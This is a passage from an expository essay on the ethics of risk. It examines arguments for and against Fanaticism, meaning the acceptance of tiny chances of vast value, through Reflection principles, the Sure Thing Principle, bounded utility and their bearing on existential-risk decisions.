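But suppose you learn how coin B landed and still know nothing about coin A. If Y yields 145 lives, X has a 1/32 chance of yielding 4,641, and that chance alone is better than 145 for sure. If Y yields 4,641, X has a 1/64 chance of yielding 297,025, which is also better. X is better whatever Y yields, so by Negative Reflection Y isn't better than X overall. This contradicts Stochastic Dominance. So Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that Fanaticism is false, which is Theorem 6.

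The problem arises because X, like the St. Petersburg game, is better than every prize it could yield. Russell and Isaacs call such gambles *improper* in *Infinite Prospects* (2020).

The premises of Theorem 5 imply Fanaticism, but two of them imply that it's false, so they can't all be true and the Indology argument is unsound. This doesn't refute Fanaticism, since you can keep it by rejecting Negative Reflection. But without that principle, the Indology case no longer counts against opponents of Fanaticism. Wilkinson objected that these opponents rank one gamble above another now, although they know that no finding could support the ranking. Fanatics do the same when they rank Y above X, since any result of coin B would reverse their ranking. Fanatics also can't dismiss the coin case for involving infinitely many possible values while still relying on the Indology case. The background in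 the Indology case needs infinitely many possible values too, because it can't have a worst one.

### The hike, the show and the sticker

Russell also raises a less serious problem, which needs only one coin toss. Suppose that neither a three-day wilderness hike nor a moving one-person show is better than the other. They needn't be equally good. If they were, adding a free sticker to the hike would make it better than the show, and it doesn't seem to. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*. Now consider three prospects:

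| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Hike | Show |
| Y | Hike + sticker | Show |
| X′ | Show | Hike |

Y is better than X, since it adds a sticker on heads and is otherwise the same. X and X′ have the same probabilities, so they're equally good. Y must therefore be better than X′ too. But on heads, Y gives you the hike and a sticker while X′ gives you the show, so Y isn't better. On tails, Y gives you the show while X′ gives you the hike, so Y isn't better then either. So by Negative Reflection, Y isn't better than X′, which is a contradiction. Y and X tie on tails, but you can avoid relying on ties by adding a sticker to the show as well.

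This argument, known as *opaque sweetening*, shows that you can't accept Stochastic Dominance, Negative Reflection and the claim that some outcomes are incomparable all together. Russell would rather reject incomparability, but he doesn't assume that controversial view. Some philosophers instead deny that prospects with the same probabilities of each outcome are equally good, and a more standard response is to reject Negative Reflection.

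If you accept Fanaticism, you have some extra reason to think that you can't compare all prospects, even if you can compare all outcomes. Russell cites Luc Lauwers's result that, if utilities have no limit, nobody can construct a complete ranking of prospects that satisfies a standard independence axiom. Such rankings exist only if we assume the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that can guarantee that something exists without giving any way to specify it.

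### Would you be better off knowing less?

You might try to avoid both objections by adopting a slightly different principle, *Positive Reflection*. According to this principle, if X is at least as good as Y given every possible answer to a question, then X is at least as good as Y before you know the answer. It doesn't apply to the hike and the show. On heads, X′ isn't at least as good as Y, because the hike with a sticker is incomparable to the show. The same is true on tails, where the show with a sticker is incomparable to the hike. Russell notes that Positive Reflection is compatible with incomparability even if we also accept Stochastic Dominance.

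Positive Reflection still rules out Fanaticism. Given any result of coin B, the unresolved X is better than Y, and therefore at least as good. By Positive Reflection, X is then at least as good as Y overall, but Stochastic Dominance implies that Y is better than X. So a fanatic who accepts Stochastic Dominance has to give up both forms of Reflection.

Russell defends Positive Reflection by appealing to the value of information. Suppose you can choose Take It, Leave It, or Take It If the Taking Is Good. The third option commits you to taking it if, once you learn the answer to some question, taking is at least as good as leaving, and to leaving it otherwise. This amounts to doing what is best given more information, so it should be at least as good as either of the other two. But if Positive Reflection fails, taking can be at least as good as leaving given every answer, yet not as good before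 you know the answer. Take It If the Taking Is Good then always leads you to take, so it's the same as Take It, which isn't as good as Leave It, and you'd do better to ignore the information.

The two coins give an example. Let taking mean choosing X, leaving mean choosing Y, and the question be how coin B landed. If you commit to choosing X whenever it's at least as good as Y given the result, you'll always choose X. Fanatics have to say that this is worse than choosing Y without knowing the result.

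Russell and Isaacs show what this could cost someone. Lin values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to an identical game played with another coin, so she pays $50 for the round trip to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still unresolved and is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had paid, so staying at home was certain to leave her $50 better off.

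Lin could avoid this by predicting her change of mind, but foresight doesn't always help. In another version, the stranger will visit her, tell her what her own ticket has paid and offer her the unresolved one for $100. Lin knows she'll accept the offer whatever her ticket has paid. She currently considers accepting worse than losing $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting.

You could reply that each of Lin's choices was reasonable when she made it, and that we shouldn't judge a person's choices at different times as a single plan. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would equally undermine the familiar arguments against changing your mind in predictable ways when a question has only finitely many answers, so it gives no reason to accept those arguments and reject the infinite version. The reply also doesn't affect Russell's own argument, which compares three options at one time. Someone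 who already rejects the finite version needn't be persuaded, but Wilkinson can't easily reject it, because his own argument starts from the idea that you should judge now as you would if you knew more.

### Wilkinson's weaker principle

The Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle, which Wilkinson uses to defend his restricted form of Separability, also applies to the Indology argument, since each finding about the Indus Valley adds the same constant to both options. It doesn't apply to X and Y, because learning how coin B landed fixes Y's outcome and leaves X as uncertain as before, so it avoids the contradiction. Its support has to come from the fact that you face the same comparison whatever you learn, not from the more general thought that you should already judge as you would if you knew more.

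An Indology argument that uses this principle must also assume that the gamble and the sure life are comparable. Suppose the sure life is at least as good as the gamble. By Background Independence, it's still at least as good when you add any constant to both. By Wilkinson's principle, the sure life plus the uncertain background is then at least as good as the gamble plus the background, which contradicts Stochastic Dominance. So the sure life isn't at least as good as the gamble. If the two are comparable, the gamble is therefore better. But if you think they're incomparable, you can accept the other premises and still reject Fanaticism.

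## Choosing which principle to give up

Fanatics who accept Stochastic Dominance can't keep either form of Reflection, but they can keep a weaker principle that rests on similar reasoning. According to the *Sure Thing Principle*, if X and Y are equally good given that an event with probability above zero doesn't happen, then they compare overall the same way they compare given that it does. For example, suppose taking an offer is exactly as good as leaving it if the weather is cold, and at least as good if it's hot. Then you can conclude, before you learn the weather, that taking the offer is at least as good as leaving it.

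You can handle any question with finitely many answers by applying the Sure Thing Principle repeatedly. If X is better than Y given each of three answers, you can start with Y and swap in X's outcomes for one answer at a time. Each swap is an improvement, because nothing else changes, and after three swaps you have X. But coin B in the last section had infinitely many possible results, so you'd never finish swapping. This is why the principle is consistent with Fanaticism, and why it can't replace Negative Reflection in the Indology argument, where the background needs infinitely many possible values. Russell notes that the principle is also consistent with incomparable options.

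### A repaired argument

Russell uses the principle in a different argument, Theorem 7. It has these premises:

- the Sure Thing Principle
- Stochastic Equivalence, on which prospects with the same probabilities are equally good
- Background Independence
- Compensation, in both its positive and negative versions
- *Simple Comparability*, on which a fair coin flip between a good outcome and a bad one is better than nothing, worse than nothing or exactly as good

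Together they imply that Fanaticism or Negative Fanaticism is true, or both.

To see why, suppose you rank gambles by expected utility, only the number of lives matters, and an unhappy life counts as minus one. By Background Independence, adding one life to every outcome never changes a ranking. This requires each extra life to add a fixed multiple of the utility that the one before it added. If the multiple is below 1, extra happy lives count for less and less, but extra unhappy lives count for more and more without limit, so Negative Fanaticism is true. If it's above 1, the reverse holds and Fanaticism is true, and if it's exactly 1, both are true.

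Russell's example is the −2⁻ⁿ scale described earlier, where the multiple is 1/2. It's bounded for happy lives, but one unhappy life has utility −2, two have −4, and 20 have −1,048,576. A one-in-a-million risk of 20 unhappy lives, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of about −2.05, so it's worse than one unhappy life for sure. If the risk is one in a trillion, 40 unhappy lives are enough to make it worse.

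The general proof doesn't assume expected utility theory. Suppose Negative Fanaticism is false. Russell shows that there must then be some loss so bad that no 50% chance of a loss, however terrible, is worse. Say it's 10 unhappy lives. If you add 10 happy lives to every outcome, Background Independence implies that a coin flip between 10 happy lives and any loss at all isn't worse than nothing. By Simple Comparability, it's at least as good as nothing. This includes a flip between gaining 10 lives and losing 10. The proof then continues:

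1. Add 10 lives to every outcome. A 50% chance of 20 lives is at least as good as 10 lives for sure.
2. In the flip between gaining 10 and losing 10, replace the gain with this 50% chance of 20. You now have a 25% chance of gaining 20, a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 25% chance of nothing. This is still at least as good as nothing.
3. By the Sure Thing Principle, you can remove the 25% chance of nothing. That leaves a 1/3 chance of gaining 20 and a 2/3 chance of losing 10.
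4. Add 10 lives again. A 1/3 chance of 30 lives is at least as good as 10 for sure.

Repeating these steps gives a 1/4 chance of 40 lives, a 1/5 chance of 50 and so on. The same steps work for any sure number above 10, so Fanaticism follows. (In Step 2 of the published proof, Russell defines a gain as x⊕y−. This appears to be a misprint for x⊕y+, because he goes on to say that the gain is better than both x and y+.)

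The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because someone who accepts the −2⁻ⁿ scale satisfies every premise but is fanatical only about losses. The Sure Thing Principle is also hard to defend without supporting Reflection, since the same considerations about regret and the value of information support both, and Reflection rules out Fanaticism. Russell doesn't think we should trust either argument yet.

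### Five ways out

Russell assumes Stochastic Dominance and transitivity and lists four options. You can accept a form of Reflection, keep only the Sure Thing Principle, reject both, or give up Simple Comparability. The first option also requires giving up either Compensation or Background Independence. The second leads to some form of Fanaticism unless you give up one of those two as well.

| View | Can keep | Gives up | Is Fanaticism true? |
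|---|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism with restricted principles | Sure Thing Principle, Background Independence, Compensation | Reflection, full Separability | Yes |
| Sum of two bounded utilities | Reflection, full Separability | Compensation | No |
| Bounded function of the total | Reflection, Compensation | Background Independence, Separability | No |
| Risk-weighting or ignoring small probabilities | Background Independence, Compensation | Sure Thing Principle, Reflection | Depends on the version |
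| Stochastic Dominance as the only requirement | Sure Thing Principle, Background Independence, Compensation | Many comparisons, Separability | No, but refusing the gamble isn't better either |

Elegance used to count in favor of Fanaticism. If you combine total utilitarianism with expected value theory, you can accept Separability and the Sure Thing Principle for all simple gambles, and you might tolerate some implausible verdicts in return. But infinite gambles force defenders of Fanaticism to restrict their principles, while opponents can keep some of them in full. Wilkinson defends Fanaticism with the restricted principles described in earlier sections.

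Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends Fanaticism about rescues without using Separability or Reflection. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. Your boat is certain to reach the small island if you head there, but has only a 1/3 chance of reaching the large one, depending on the weather. Suppose you don't know who is where, and each of the five is equally likely to be on the small island. Heading there gives everyone a 1/5 chance of survival. Heading for the large island gives everyone a 4/15 chance (4/5 × 1/3), so that's better. Finding out who is where doesn't change how many people you'd save in calm or stormy weather. So if it doesn't matter which people you save, the large island is still the better choice. The argument works for any numbers, as long as heading for the large island would save more people on average.

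Like the arguments Russell tests, this one has problems in infinite cases. Kowalczyk imagines an infinite row of people in danger. One plan saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27 and so on. In those same cases, the other plan saves the second person, the third and fourth, the fifth to eighth and so on. Everyone has a better chance under the first plan. The second person's chance, for example, is 2/3 rather than 1/3. Yet both plans save the same number of people whatever happens, so they should be equally good.

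Kowalczyk replies that "better" may have no single correct meaning in infinite cases. He compares this to Galileo's puzzle about square numbers. You can pair each whole number with its square, which suggests there are equally many of both, but the squares are only some of the whole numbers. We can extend "as many as" to infinite collections in several ways, all of which agree about finite ones. If "better" is similar, we don't have to choose which premise to restrict, and Fanaticism about rescues is true whichever meaning we pick.

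This would answer Russell's complaint that the restrictions are arbitrary. But someone with a bounded utility scale can treat the two plans for the infinite row as equally good without adding restrictions for infinite cases. They reject the first step instead, even when there are only five people. Kowalczyk still needs a reason to exclude what they mean by "better".

The islands also show a problem with bounded utility. If saving n lives has utility n/(n + 1), the small island scores 1/2 and the large one scores 4/15 (1/3 × 4/5). So you'd head for the small island, even in the version where this lowers everyone's chance of survival. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows more generally that if the value of an outcome is the sum of people's welfare, bounded theories sometimes recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. But the small island also wins,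 by 1 to 2/3, on the √n scale, which is unbounded and fanatical. The objection therefore applies to caution about totals more generally, and someone who thinks it's reasonable to make sure that at least one person survives won't be persuaded by it.

Each of the two bounded models also has its own drawback. If you apply n/(n + 1) to each galaxy separately and add the results, you can ignore a galaxy your choice doesn't affect, since it contributes the same amount to both options. But one life in each galaxy has a total utility of 1, which no number of lives in a single galaxy can reach. If you instead add up all the lives before applying n/(n + 1), it doesn't matter where people live. But as an earlier example showed, adding 1,000 lives to every outcome can reverse your choice. Russell finds this even stranger than a failure of Separability, because it can happen when you know exactly what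 is going on far away.

Rejecting the Sure Thing Principle doesn't always avoid fanaticism. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets you give a chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. Wilkinson points out that the theory is often still fanatical if utility is unbounded, because a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith defend ignoring small enough probabilities. But if two options differ only in an event you ignore, you have to call them equally good, even though one is better given that event. Russell adds that without the Sure Thing Principle, you can regret a choice whatever you learn, or be better off knowing less, even in simple cases such as a single coin toss.

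In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney defends the last view in the table. He treats Stochastic Dominance as the only requirement on choices under risk, so when neither option dominates the other, neither is better. Without background uncertainty, this means a 99% chance of a million lives isn't better than one life for sure, because the sure life gives you a higher chance of getting at least one. Wide enough background uncertainty can restore such comparisons, as the last section showed. Russell calls this rejection of Fanaticism "half-hearted", because on this view accepting a fanatical gamble isn't worse than refusing it.

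All four alternatives can avoid Fanaticism, but only by being timid or leaving some of the devil's trades unranked. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), who are also sceptical of Fanaticism, note in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* that an opponent can accept timidity.

### Small chances and small changes

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices are rarely between a sure good and a small chance of a greater one. If you donate to prevent human extinction, for example, you slightly raise humanity's already decent chance of surviving. People who dislike long shots will probably dislike this one too, so he considers a broader opposition to such bets. On this view, there's some improvement and some probability such that you should always prefer the sure improvement to moving that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is.

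Tarsney shows that this leads you in a circle. Each number in the table below is how many times you've applied the improvement. The table uses a probability of 1/3 to keep it small.

| Option | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

From a starting point of 0, 4 and 4, you can reach B by improving every state by one, or A by raising only the first state by four. If you prefer the sure improvement, you prefer B to A. For the same reason, you prefer C to B and D to C. But D is worse than A in every state. With a threshold of one in a billion, you'd need a billion states, but your preferences would still form a cycle.

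The argument assumes that every outcome could be at least slightly better, that a sure better outcome is preferable to a sure worse one, and that preferences shouldn't go in circles. These assumptions are weaker than those of any argument for Fanaticism discussed so far. Tarsney still doesn't conclude that Fanaticism is true. He suggests leaving some preferences open and sticking to the choices you've already made. You could then trade A for B and B for C, but you'd have to refuse D.

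### Existential risk

Accepting or rejecting Fanaticism doesn't settle any particular decision about existential risk. Fanatics only have to agree that some finite future would justify giving up 100,000 lives for a 10⁻²⁴ chance of it. On the √n scale, that future would need to contain 10⁵³ lives, and ours may not contain that many. Opponents of Fanaticism can accept the same gamble if they set a high enough ceiling on value. You can test how much a case depends on Fanaticism by checking whether it still holds with a reasonable ceiling on the value of the future. The case for Bostrom's one-percentage-point reduction in risk easily does.

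Much smaller reductions can pass it too. Suppose extinction would leave a total of 100 billion lives, while survival would lead to a million times as many. Let n hundred billion lives have utility n/(n + 1), so that extinction has utility 1/2 and survival almost 1. If the risk of extinction is 10%, cutting it by one in 20 million is about as good as adding 100,000 lives for sure. The extra lives add almost nothing if humanity survives, because utility is then already close to its upper bound. If the risk is only 1%, the extra lives matter even less, and cutting the risk by one in 200 million is about as good as adding them. This illustrates Tarsney's point that people with bounded utilities may still prefer tiny reductions in risk to sure benefits. But a reduction of 10⁻²⁴ would be far too small.

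You can ignore small probabilities and still give full weight to small changes in probability. The most plausible version that Tarsney discusses is *tail discounting*, on which you ignore, for instance, the best 0.01% and worst 0.01% of what each option might lead to. This may exclude the very largest futures. But if extinction and survival are both fairly likely, neither falls entirely within the ignored part, so you value even a 10⁻²⁴ reduction in the probability of extinction just as an expected value theorist would.

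Kosonen likewise argues that discounting small probabilities need not defeat concern for the far future. This is harder to defend if you ignore the unlikely states in which your own action makes the difference. Suppose a million donors each have a one-in-100-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so that together they have a 1% chance. If each of them ignores their own chance, nobody donates. Kosonen considers judging such actions by the difference people make together, but also discusses problems with this. Barrett's difference-making view gives the opposite result for a single donor. Tarsney objects that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, rather than the difference we make.

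If a case for reducing existential risk fails when value has a ceiling, and also fails when tiny probabilities are discounted, its supporters need Fanaticism or something close to it. Russell's results don't refute them. But since fanatics violate both Separability and Reflection, supporters can no longer argue that refusing the gamble is absurd because it violates one of those principles. They can turn to the restricted principles, but Theorem 7 may not help them, because if only Negative Fanaticism is true, a tiny chance of securing enormous numbers of happy lives may not justify a great sacrifice, even though a tiny chance of preventing enormous suffering can.

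Even a convinced fanatic may find such a case hard to judge. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who tells you that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, an average of 1.25 lives. But if that probability could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so you can't tell whether donating is better than an option that is certain to save one person. This uncertainty helps explain why such gambles make us uneasy, but it isn't a reason to refuse them. If errors in either direction are equally likely, an expected value theorist would still use 1.25 and donate.
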